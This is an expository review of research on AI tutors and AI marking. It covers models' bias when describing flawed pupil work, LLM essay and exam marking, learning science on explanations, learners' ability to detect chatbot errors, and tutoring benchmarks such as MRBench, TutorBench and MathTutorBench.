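Real pupils' work is messier than these typed solutions. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2025 on 2,030 images of pupils' handwritten and hand-drawn work. Teachers had described the work and answered questions about it, such as how many squares a pupil had drawn.

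Every model was worse at describing work that contained a mistake than work that was correct. Among answers to the same problem, the drop was 6 to 10 percentage points. A gap remained when one of the researchers redrew a sample of the images neatly, so messy handwriting doesn't fully explain it.

One likely cause is a bias toward correct work. In one example, a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but a model answered 9, the number in a correct drawing. For the four models examined more closely, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of flawed work matched what pupils with correct solutions had done. This resembles the correct answer trap, but here the model reports a correct solution that isn't on the page.

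The models did worst on questions about whether the pupil had made a mistake. Some reported errors that weren't there, while others missed real ones. Giving the models a teacher's written description of the work helped, but they still did worse on these questions than on other types without the description, so reading the image is only part of the difficulty.

### Marking essays

Essays have no answer key, so a marker has to judge the argument itself. In the Cambridge-led study *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and tested it on the rest.

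The average of the three models' marks, weighted by their past accuracy, fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of the assignments from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The models' marks were too close to the middle of the scale. Assignments with a human mark below 50 got about 12 points too many, and those with a first-class mark (70 or above) got about 12 too few. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average.

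A second human marker would also narrow the difference, because an unusually high mark is partly luck. If two people's marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of $r$, a 10-point difference in one person's marks corresponds to a difference of about $10r$ in the other's. The studies that Corsi and colleagues cite found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers of comparable work, so the second person's marks would differ by roughly 5 to 9 points. The models' marks are still much too close together, but the problem is smaller than it appears from the raw figures.

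Averaging different judges' scores improved the marking of olympiad proofs, but here it barely improved on the best single model. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Two models may therefore agree on an essay mark because they share a bias.

The models' marks also depended more on the surface of the writing than human marks did. Measures such as length, vocabulary and sentence complexity, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Work with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models but not from people. Part of the gap may be because a single human mark contains more random variation, which no measure of the text could explain. Even so, students who learn that a model rewards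 complex sentences have a reason to write them.

The University of Cambridge's own account of the project, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, suggests having a second person review work when the human and AI marks differ greatly. This could catch some mistakes, but the models differ most from people on the best and worst essays, so many reviews would go to work the first marker had judged correctly.

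*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reported a much more favourable result for younger students' work. It used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. The measure of agreement runs from 0 for chance to 1 for identical marks.

| Subject | Agreement between the two examiners | Best model's average agreement with the examiners |
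|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The researchers work for Medly AI, which made the mock exams, and the English result comes from eight questions. The study is still good evidence that models can mark some school exams about as consistently as a second examiner. The answers covered the full range of attainment, which makes it easier to agree on their order than when most marks are in the 60s. The models also had a mark scheme for each question, while the full rubrics in the psychology study described a university's general standards.

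Those general rubrics did not improve any of the three models' marking, and they made Gemini's worse. More specific guidance doesn't always remove bias either. When Claude Code marked handwritten university exams using three rubric files, its marks were still too high by an average of 0.68 out of 20, according to *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026).

### Making wrong rules visible

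The simplest remedy for the correct answer trap is to choose numbers for which known wrong rules give wrong answers. Swapping the numbers in the subtraction question may not be enough, because Rittle-Johnson and colleagues list another common error on this question, misapplying the saying that two negatives make a positive. A pupil who does this might take the difference between 8 and 5 and make the answer positive.

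| Method | (−8) − (−5) | (−5) − (−8) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | −3 | 3 |
| Find the difference, then make it negative | −3 | −3 |
| Find the difference, then make it positive | 3 | 3 |

Each question exposes one wrong rule but not the other, so the pupil should do both. The fractions question is easier to fix. In $A/20 = 9/15$ the correct answer is 12, while subtracting 9 from 15 still gives 6. A program could test a list of known wrong rules on every new exercise before a pupil sees it. This takes almost no computation and doesn't need a model to interpret an explanation, but it works only for rules that someone has already described.

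Mark schemes help when a model does have to judge an explanation. In the follow-up by Imran and Bulathwela, Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 25.4% of sound answers when it had no description of the expected method and 18.0% when it had one. Its detection rate did not change. The mark scheme therefore mainly benefited pupils whose reasoning was sound, about 160 of whom avoided a false flag in the test set.

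A tutor can ask another question when an explanation is unclear. Pupils' explanations averaged 16 words, and some were too short for anyone to judge. Imran and Bulathwela therefore have the model sort responses into four groups: clear reasoning, needs clarification, misconception detected, and wrong answer. When a response is unclear, the model asks about the missing step or sets a similar problem on which the rule the pupil may be using would fail. If it suspects a misconception, it checks before alerting the teacher.

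A follow-up question can also help tell one misconception from another. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) reports that in a map of skills and errors from Eedi, 93.8% of skills are linked to at least two misconceptions. These links do not show that different misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer, but they are a reason not to settle on the first explanation that fits.

Imran and Bulathwela argue that false alarms do little harm if they only lead to a question, because explaining one's reasoning is good practice anyway. That is sensible for an occasional question, but Gemma 4 classified only 62% of the sound answers as clear, so more than a third of the pupils who had reasoned correctly would get a question. Some of them might conclude that their method was wrong, or stop writing explanations because these lead to more work. The researchers have generated follow-up questions for seven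 flawed cases, but no pupils have answered them yet.

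## What learners need from an explanation

After finding a student's mistake, a tutor has to explain it. Research on learning suggests that besides being true, a good explanation should limit how much the student has to hold in mind, give the reasons for its steps, match the student's level, start from what the student thinks, and leave the student some of the work. One reply often can't do all of this, because a fuller explanation leaves the student less to work out, while a shorter one may be too hard to follow.

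### Worked examples and self-explanation

A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some algebra students solve every practice problem themselves, while others studied a worked example before each problem they solved. The students with examples needed less time to learn, then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

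The benefit of worked examples is usually explained by the limits of working memory. A beginner facing $3(x-2) = 2x + 5$ has to remember the goal, search for a useful move and do the arithmetic, which leaves little attention for learning the method. A worked example removes the search. *Working Memory and Instructional Fit* recommends fading the examples, which means leaving out more steps as the student improves, until the student solves whole problems alone.

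Students learn more from a text if they explain it to themselves. In a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues, 14 eighth-graders read a passage on blood circulation and explained each sentence to themselves, while 10 others read the passage twice. The students who explained it improved more. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* treats self-explanation as a possible reason why worked examples help.

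Students can explain a solution to themselves only if they can find or work out the reasons for its steps. In the earlier example, seeing 9 added to both sides of $x^2 + 6x = 7$ helps a student solve $x^2 + 10x = 11$ only if the student knows why the number was 9.

### Why novices and advanced students need different explanations

Worked examples help students less as they learn, and can eventually hinder them. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews experiments on this pattern going back to the mid-1990s. An advanced student already knows the method, so a detailed explanation is just more text to read and compare with what they know.

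The same reversal occurs with other kinds of support. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* mentions an experiment in which explanatory text beside an animation helped novices, but experts did better without it. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes another in which adding a long verbal explanation to an equation did not help advanced students, who could understand the equation by itself.

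According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a 2025 meta-analysis of the reversal by Tetzlaff and colleagues combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. But the reversal may not apply to every subject. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites studies where examples helped both novices and advanced learners with legal and medical cases, possibly because such skills take longer to master. The reversal is best established in rule-based subjects such as school algebra.

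So no single level of detail is right for everyone, and a tutor has to estimate what the student knows. Few AI tutors are built to do this. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only 20 included an explicit estimate of the student's knowledge or state of mind, and in 14 of those the estimate affected what the tutor did next.

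### Starting from what the student thinks

An explanation can also address the idea behind a student's mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested this with an AI system that advised people on decisions. Some explanations contrasted the recommended choice with the one the person would probably have made, and others with a random alternative. People learned more from the first kind, scoring 0.47 on average compared with 0.41 for the second.

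A more recent experiment found no such benefit. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems, which none of them could do at the start. In one problem, a dog yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length $x$, so the right equation is $2x + 2y - 10 = 500$.

The participants solved three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a pre-written explanation and a diagram. A third saw all of this plus two or three sentences from a language model about their own error. The fourth talked to a Socratic tutor, a chatbot that asked guiding questions instead of giving the answer.

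| Feedback | Time on practice (minutes) | Score on harder versions of the practised problems (%) | Agreement that the instruction "prepared me well" (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 | 41 | 3.8 |
| Pre-written explanation | 6.8 | 48 | 3.9 |
| Explanation of own error added | 7.3 | 42 | 4.1 |
| Socratic tutor | 13.3 | 54 | 4.7 |

The group that also read about their own errors scored slightly lower than the group that read only the pre-written explanation, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Asher and colleagues point out that the personal explanation was added to the general one, so it may have been redundant or just more to read. The experiment shows that naming the error in a few extra sentences may achieve very little, but it doesn't show that a tutor can ignore the student's idea.

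The Socratic tutor worked from the student's idea by asking questions. One participant left out a whole side of the dog yard because of the gate and wrote $x + 2y = 500$. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it. The participant replied with the correct equation.

### Giving help and holding it back

Teachers and researchers have long disagreed about how much students should work out for themselves. In 2006 Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that teaching with minimal guidance does not work, because beginners can't search for a method and learn it at the same time. On this view, a student who can't answer a question may not be able to answer the guiding questions meant to help either.

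The opposing view is that students learn from productive struggle. A 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur compared lessons that began with a problem to lessons that began with instruction. Across 53 studies, students who tried the problem first learned more, by about 0.36 standard deviations, though the results for grades 2 to 5 leaned toward instruction first. Both groups received instruction, so this is evidence for delaying the explanation rather than omitting it.

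Students taught by a Socratic tutor did better on the practised skills than those who read explanations, although Asher and colleagues had expected the tutor to waste time. The tutored students scored 9 percentage points, or 0.24 standard deviations, higher than the average of the two groups that read explanations. The tutor led them to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors. They also found the session less frustrating than reading explanations, and those who started with the lowest scores felt the greatest reduction in effort.

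The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the advantage did not extend to two test questions that went beyond the practised skills. The Socratic group also practised for six minutes longer, in which time the other groups could have done two or three more problems. Nobody knows whether those problems would have helped as much. The test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure what the participants remembered later.

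Still, the best-supported approach combines the two views. A full explanation or worked example is better when the student doesn't know the parts of the method or just needs a fact, such as a definition. If the student has made an attempt and can reach the answer through smaller questions, asking those questions is better than giving the answer. Classroom trials have found that students who can ask a chatbot for the answer before trying tend to learn less. The Socratic tutor in this experiment required an attempt first but gave the answer after six unsuccessful replies, which helps students for whom the questions are too hard.

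### Three correct replies to one mistake

Suppose a student makes the mistake from the earlier example, turning $3(x-2) = 2x+5$ into $3x - 2 = 2x + 5$, and gets $x = 7$. A tutor could reply in any of these ways:

- **Full solution:** The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the equation becomes $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$. Subtract $2x$ from both sides to get $x - 6 = 5$, then add 6 to get $x = 11$.
- **Hint:** Look at your first line again. What does the 3 multiply?
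- **Probing question:** How would you multiply out $4(y+5)$, and how do you decide what the 4 multiplies?

The research above suggests what each reply would offer different students, though no experiment has compared these three.

| Reply | Novice | Advanced student |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | Shows the whole method and the reason for the key step, but the student may copy the 11 without comparing the lines | Gives the answer, but takes away a correction the student could have made alone |
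| Hint | Shows where to look, but is little use to someone who believes the 3 multiplies only the $x$ | Probably enough to fix a slip in seconds, with nearly all the work left to the student |
| Probing question | Can reveal a wrong rule, but takes another exchange and teaches little by itself | Can confirm that the mistake was a slip, but may feel like a detour |

The probing question is most useful when the tutor doesn't know which kind of student it has. An answer of $4y + 5$ suggests a wrong rule, so the full solution would be a sensible next reply. An answer of $4y + 20$ suggests a slip, so the hint should be enough.

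All three replies are mathematically sound, so a check for errors would pass them all. A final-answer check would give the full solution the same mark as a reply containing only the number 11.

### Explanations that fail in use

Some replies look helpful but would not help the student. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in language learning. A system may correct every small slip, so the learner can't tell which matter. It may supply a corrected sentence without explaining what was wrong with the original. It may approve the grammar of a job application that is far too informal, or treat one variety of English as the only correct one.

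A system may also be too sure of its diagnosis. A learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb may not know the correct form, may have misunderstood the context, or may have overlooked the subject of the sentence. Each cause needs a different explanation, and confidently explaining the wrong cause could reinforce the learner's confusion. Knight and colleagues noticed these patterns in early tests of leading models but do not report how often they occur.

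A good explanation can also fail when the tutor just repeats it. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a student who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, the tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides, divide by 2, and get $x = 4$. The instructions are correct, but she struggles to decide which term to deal with first. If the equation is $2x + 3 = 11$, dividing first is also valid as long as she divides every term, so she needs a reason to subtract first. A human tutor would probably ask what she was thinking or try another approach.

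The best figures on how often explanations fail come from adult users, mostly students. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college and university educators had set up by writing instructions for a language model. A model judge checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure. On a sample of 45 conversations, its labels closely matched those two researchers had agreed on.

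| Failure | Example | Share of conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | Leaves out the closing summary | 53.8 |
| Too much content at once | Answers "what is a variable?" with 600 words and six new terms | 27.1 |
| Too many questions at once | Asks four questions and gets the reply "yes" | 21.1 |
| Incorrect content | Gives the derivative of $x^3$ as $3x$ | 10.1 |
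| Solution given too early | Solves a pasted problem in the first reply | 8.6 |
| Too many guiding questions | Gives five hints for a definition the student could look up | 5.7 |
| Misjudged level | Uses limits to explain division to someone new to fractions | 10 or less |
| Missed error | Accepts 7 × 8 = 54 | 10 or less |
| False error | Rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer | 10 or less |

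Content overload, question overload or both occurred in 37.1% of the conversations, so overload was more than three times as common as incorrect content. The 53.8% figure is weaker evidence about explanations because it includes any missing step in the teacher's plan. Five chatbots also account for more than half the conversations, and several of the most used ones mainly answered questions about the syllabus. This may also make the low rates for missed and false errors misleading, because a chatbot can only misjudge work that a student submits, and many of these students probably didn't submit any.

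*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* tested that kind of judgment on logic exercises, using 10,836 pairs of solutions and feedback from seven AI tutors. The tutors almost always recognised the best step, but too often rejected valid but roundabout steps and approved wrong ones. As a result, the students who most need accurate feedback, those who don't find the best step, are the least likely to get it.

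Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the most common failures by adding instructions to ten of the chatbots. In a test with 200 college students playing the intended users, content overload fell from 39.7% of conversations to 7.6%, and excessive guiding questions fell from 17.5% to 0.8%. But the share in which the chatbot gave the solution too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. That rise could be chance, though a chatbot that asks fewer questions might plausibly give more answers. In 57.1% of the original conversations with an early solution, the chatbot also began teaching without finding out what the student knew or had tried.

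### What happens when the tutor is wrong

An ordinary conversation can't show how much a false explanation harms learning, because nobody knows what the student would have learned without it. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore built an introductory statistics chatbot and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, could use an online textbook and search engines while they worked. They could also press a button to report a suspicious reply, and they received a small bonus for reporting problems.

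Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Some of this gap may come from participants copying wrong replies into their answers. However, Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning and participants' confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

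Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is a poor strategy for beginners. Those with less prior knowledge had a larger drop in practice accuracy, and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Li suggests introducing a chatbot after students have learned the basics. This would reduce the harm but also withhold the chatbot from beginners, who benefit most from full explanations.

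*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 252 learners received twelve mathematics problems. Three groups got feedback that contained errors every time, half the time or never, and a fourth got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always accurate improved more than those without feedback but, surprisingly, so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. The paper does not report a significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time.

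Steinbach and colleagues think that learners noticed the constant errors and worked harder to understand the problems, which fits the extra time and confusion recorded in this group. But the tests before and after used identical questions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems. The result doesn't justify tolerating errors in a tutor. Rare, plausible errors, like those of a mostly reliable chatbot, are probably more dangerous than constant ones because students have less reason to suspect them.

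*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between minor and more harmful errors in feedback on statistics exams. A student might be briefly confused if the model rejects €0.30 when the expected answer is 30 cents. A well-worded but false explanation of a statistical concept is worse because the student may learn it.

Warning pupils that a tutor can be wrong has had mixed results. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) describes a study of 252 seventh-graders. The researchers told some of them that their tutor could make mistakes, although its hints were pre-written and accurate. The warned pupils asked for more hints than the others (1.09 per step against 0.75) but made about as many errors. The researchers could not compare what the pupils had learned because classes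 were cancelled.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics study, found that shorter replies helped learners notice errors of logic. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, and so didn't show students which replies to check, led fewer people to adopt its wrong answers, but its effect on learning was mixed.

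Factual errors may be rare in a well-tested school tutor. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM in British classrooms and flagged five as inaccurate, or about 0.1%. At that rate, most of a pupil's difficulties with explanations would not come from false statements.

### Why a clear explanation can feel like understanding

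Students are also poor judges of whether an explanation has worked. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) describes how learners often finish even a good explanation believing they understand more than they do. Following a solution is much easier than producing one, but a student who follows each line easily can easily assume they could have written it themselves. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites Koriat and Bjork's 2005 finding that people become overconfident when material feels fluent.

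One remedy is to make people produce the explanation themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt they knew how a zip or a bicycle worked, but their confidence dropped sharply when they had to explain it in detail. A tutor could do the same by asking a student to solve a new equation before calling the topic finished.

Chatbots can produce the same overconfidence. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides gave 85 people two learning tasks. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest gains without a matching rise in frustration.

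A written explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures this as

$$\text{false trust} = P(\text{the answer is wrong} \mid \text{the user judges it correct}).$$

Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer led to a very high rate of false trust. The rate was lowest when users saw arguments both for and against the answer. The exact rates are uncertain because each group had only 25 people. Still, the finding suggests that a tutor should mention the weak points of its own argument.

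Students sometimes prefer effective teaching. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* warns that features students enjoy may reduce learning, but the Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment received the highest ratings and produced the highest scores. The ratings were misleading for the other groups. People who received any kind of explanation rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than people who saw only the correct answer, but the experiment found no reliable difference in what they learned.

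Model judges can make a similar mistake. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned no more from explanations that a language model wrote and model judges rated highly than they did on their own. Short explanations by experts, which focused on the main decision rule, helped the participants who started out stronger. These comparisons were exploratory and used small groups, but the results have a plausible cause, since the rating criteria did not penalize explanations that were too complex for the learner.

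## Scoring the replies of AI tutors

A tutoring benchmark gives a model a conversation that ends with a student's mistake or confusion, and the model writes the tutor's next message. People or a model judge then score the message for pedagogical quality, meaning how well it meets a list of criteria for good teaching. Unlike final-answer accuracy, this score can give credit for a good hint that doesn't contain the answer, but its quality depends on the criteria and on how well the judges apply them.

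### Eight questions about one reply

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who says that 5 × 6 is 50. The tutor replies that 5 × 10 is 50 and 5 × 6 is something else, then asks the student to try again. In MRBench, a benchmark that began with 192 mathematics conversations, human raters judge such replies on eight dimensions based on research about learning.

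| Dimension | Question for the raters | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognise that the student made a mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does it show where the mistake is? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does it give away the final answer? | No |
| Providing guidance | Does it offer a useful hint, explanation or question? | Yes |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
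| Coherence | Does it fit what the student said? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes |

A tutor's score on a dimension $d$ is the share of its $N$ replies that received the desired label:

$$\text{score}_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{label}_{i,d} = \text{desired}_d].$$

On dimensions such as guidance, raters can also answer "to some extent", which counts as a failure under this score. *AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that uses the same data, gives such replies half credit. If 60% of a tutor's replies get a "yes", 30% a "to some extent" and 10% a "no", the tutor scores 60% without half credit and 75% with it.

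No reply to the student who forgot to multiply the 2 in $3(x-2) = 2x+5$ is likely to score well on every dimension. A full solution shows exactly where the mistake is but reveals the answer. The probing question about how to multiply out $4(y+5)$ never mentions the mistake, so raters who followed the definitions closely would mark it down for identification and location, even when it is the most useful reply.

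### Whether software can do the rating

Human ratings take time, and every new model needs new ones. Kochmar and colleagues organised the BEA 2025 shared task, a competition to test whether software could replace the raters. They extended MRBench to 491 conversations, each with replies from seven language models, an expert tutor and in some cases a novice. More than 50 teams received human labels for 2,476 replies and had to predict the labels of 1,547 others on four of the dimensions, so the results measure how well the software rates replies, not how well the tutors teach.

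The main measure was macro F1, which computes an F1 score for each of the three labels and averages them, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. If a share $p$ of the replies deserves a "yes", a program that always answers "yes" gets

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

For mistake identification, $p$ was 0.736, so this program would score only 28% despite being right 74% of the time.

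| Dimension | Best macro F1 (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy of always giving the most common label (%) | Best F1 with "yes" and "to some extent" merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 71.8 | 88.0 | 73.6 | 91.9 |
| Mistake location | 59.8 | 76.8 | 58.1 | 84.0 |
| Providing guidance | 58.3 | 70.5 | 53.1 | 78.6 |
| Actionability | 70.9 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 86.6 |

The programs were much better at separating bad replies from the rest than at telling good replies from partly good ones. Guidance was the hardest dimension by every measure in the table except gain in accuracy over the baseline, which was smallest for mistake identification.

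Across all submissions, the automatic raters' labels also differed from the human ones for 37% of the expert tutors' replies but only 20% of GPT-4's. One reason may be that human tutors can be brief. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, quote a human tutor whose whole reply was "Why are you adding 10mph?" By contrast, every team correctly labelled some replies that used stock phrases about a small mistake in the student's solution. A benchmark that relies on automatic raters may undervalue expert tutors, who should be its standard.

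Tutors can also be recognised by their style. In a separate track, the best program achieved a macro F1 of 97% at identifying which of the nine tutors had written a reply, though it could work partly by elimination because each conversation has at most one reply from each tutor. Still, a model judge might recognise and favour replies that resemble its own, and the competition didn't test for this bias.

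Asking a strong general model to rate the replies is simpler, but early results were poor. Naeem and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a small, two-billion-parameter model they had trained on the human labels.

| Dimension | GPT-5's agreement with the human label (%) | Small trained model's agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 67 | 86 |
| Mistake location | 68 | 67 |
| Providing guidance | 70 | 63 |
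| Actionability | 58 | 70 |

On mistake identification, GPT-5 matched human ratings less often than always answering "yes" would have. That doesn't mean GPT-5 was a poor judge of teaching. The small model was trained on more than 2,000 labelled replies, so it could learn how these particular raters distinguished "yes" from "to some extent". It also had a mild bias toward "yes" when people had given a lower label. Newer models may do better, but developers who want to use one as a judge should first compare its ratings with human ratings of the same kind of reply.

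### When the raters may be wrong

The human labels aren't perfect either. Four raters who labelled 200 of the conversations had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. This measure compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A value of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, is good for judgments like these, but careful people still disagree on many of the replies.

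The conversation that the automatic raters had the most trouble with suggests that some labels are also questionable. The student has to work out how much each person in a family of seven gets from 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies if everyone "gets the same number of each dessert". The student first divides the total and answers six of each. After a hint from the tutor, the student correctly gets six cookies, nine pieces of candy and three brownies, but objects that these numbers aren't the same.

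Llama 3.1 405B replied that the three numbers don't have to match and that the second solution is therefore correct. The raters gave this reply a "no" on all four dimensions. The human expert told the student that the question was confusing and that the answer should be 18. The problem doesn't ask for 18, which is each person's total. The raters gave the expert's reply a "yes" for locating the mistake and a "to some extent" for identifying it.

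Kochmar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem's ambiguous wording. But the Llama reply seems better, because it clears up exactly what the student had misread and confirms an answer the student had already found. A rater looking for a wrong calculation in the student's last message would not find one, and might miss that the reply corrects a wrong interpretation.

### A separate rubric for each student

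General criteria can't specify what a particular student needs to hear. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate rubric, written by subject experts, for each of its 1,490 cases in high-school and introductory college science, mathematics and computing. In each case, the AI tutor has to give a new explanation to a student who didn't follow the first, feedback on a wrong solution, or a hint for an unfinished one. More than half of the cases include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work.

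A rubric has between 3 and 39 pass/fail criteria. Important ones have a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as giving the answer when the task was to give a hint, have a weight of −5. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $r_i$ is 1 when the judge finds that it applies, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

Suppose the rubric for the equation above has two important criteria, two minor ones and a penalty for stating that $x = 11$. A hint that misses one minor criterion scores 11/12, or 92%. If it also states that $x = 11$, its score drops to 6/12, or 50%.

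The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (0.78 against 0.75, on 250 cases). The judges of general teaching quality did worse, probably because deciding whether a reply's guidance is good is harder than deciding whether it mentions a specific error.

Srinivasa and colleagues tested 16 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.7%. In November 2026, Muse Spark led Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was third, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 53.0%.

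Scale Labs describes a score of 55.7% as failing nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria. This gives the wrong impression of ordinary use because the researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard, keeping a case only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. The scores can rank models on difficult cases but can't show how often a typical student gets a poor reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models, so the selection also removed many of the cases it handled well.

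The differences between skills are more informative. On average, models met about 53% of the criteria for recognising which of a student's steps were right or wrong, but only 33% of those for including examples or analogies. Among the tasks, they did worst at explaining something again to a student who was still confused, averaging 47%, compared with 54% for giving hints. However, the experts based each rubric on an ideal reply they wrote themselves, so a good reply that explains the idea without an analogy can lose points just because the expert used one.

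### Whether better solvers make better tutors

Researchers disagree about how a model's ability to solve problems relates to its ability to teach. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off between the two. It tested solving on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and teaching by having each model continue a conversation with a student who had made a mistake. A small reward model then compared each reply with the one a human teacher had given.

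To train the reward model, they used pairs of replies in which one had more of the desired features, such as a guiding question, while the other might contain part of the solution. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$, training in its basic form minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores much higher. On 482 pairs of replies, the reward model ranked an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time, while general models with a prompt managed less than 70%. The experts had improved the novices' replies, often by replacing a stated answer with a hint or question. The test therefore checks much the same distinction that the reward model had learned from its training data.

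| Model | Problems solved (%) | Replies preferred to the teacher's, short prompt (%) | Replies preferred, detailed teaching prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 64 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 63 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 50 | 82 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (built for tutoring) | 94 | 64 | 68 |
| SocraticLM (built for tutoring) | 73 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B (built for solving) | 88 | 6 | 7 |

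The best evidence for a trade-off is in the last two rows, because SocraticLM's developers made it by training Qwen2.5 Math to tutor. After that training, its replies were much better but its solving was worse. However, LearnLM had the highest solving score and, with the short prompt, tied for the highest teaching score. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.06 across all eight models in the study, and about +0.33 without Qwen2.5 Math. Neither figure means much with so few models, but they don't suggest that strong solvers are generally worse tutors. The results are better evidence that training a model for only one of these tasks can make it worse at the other.

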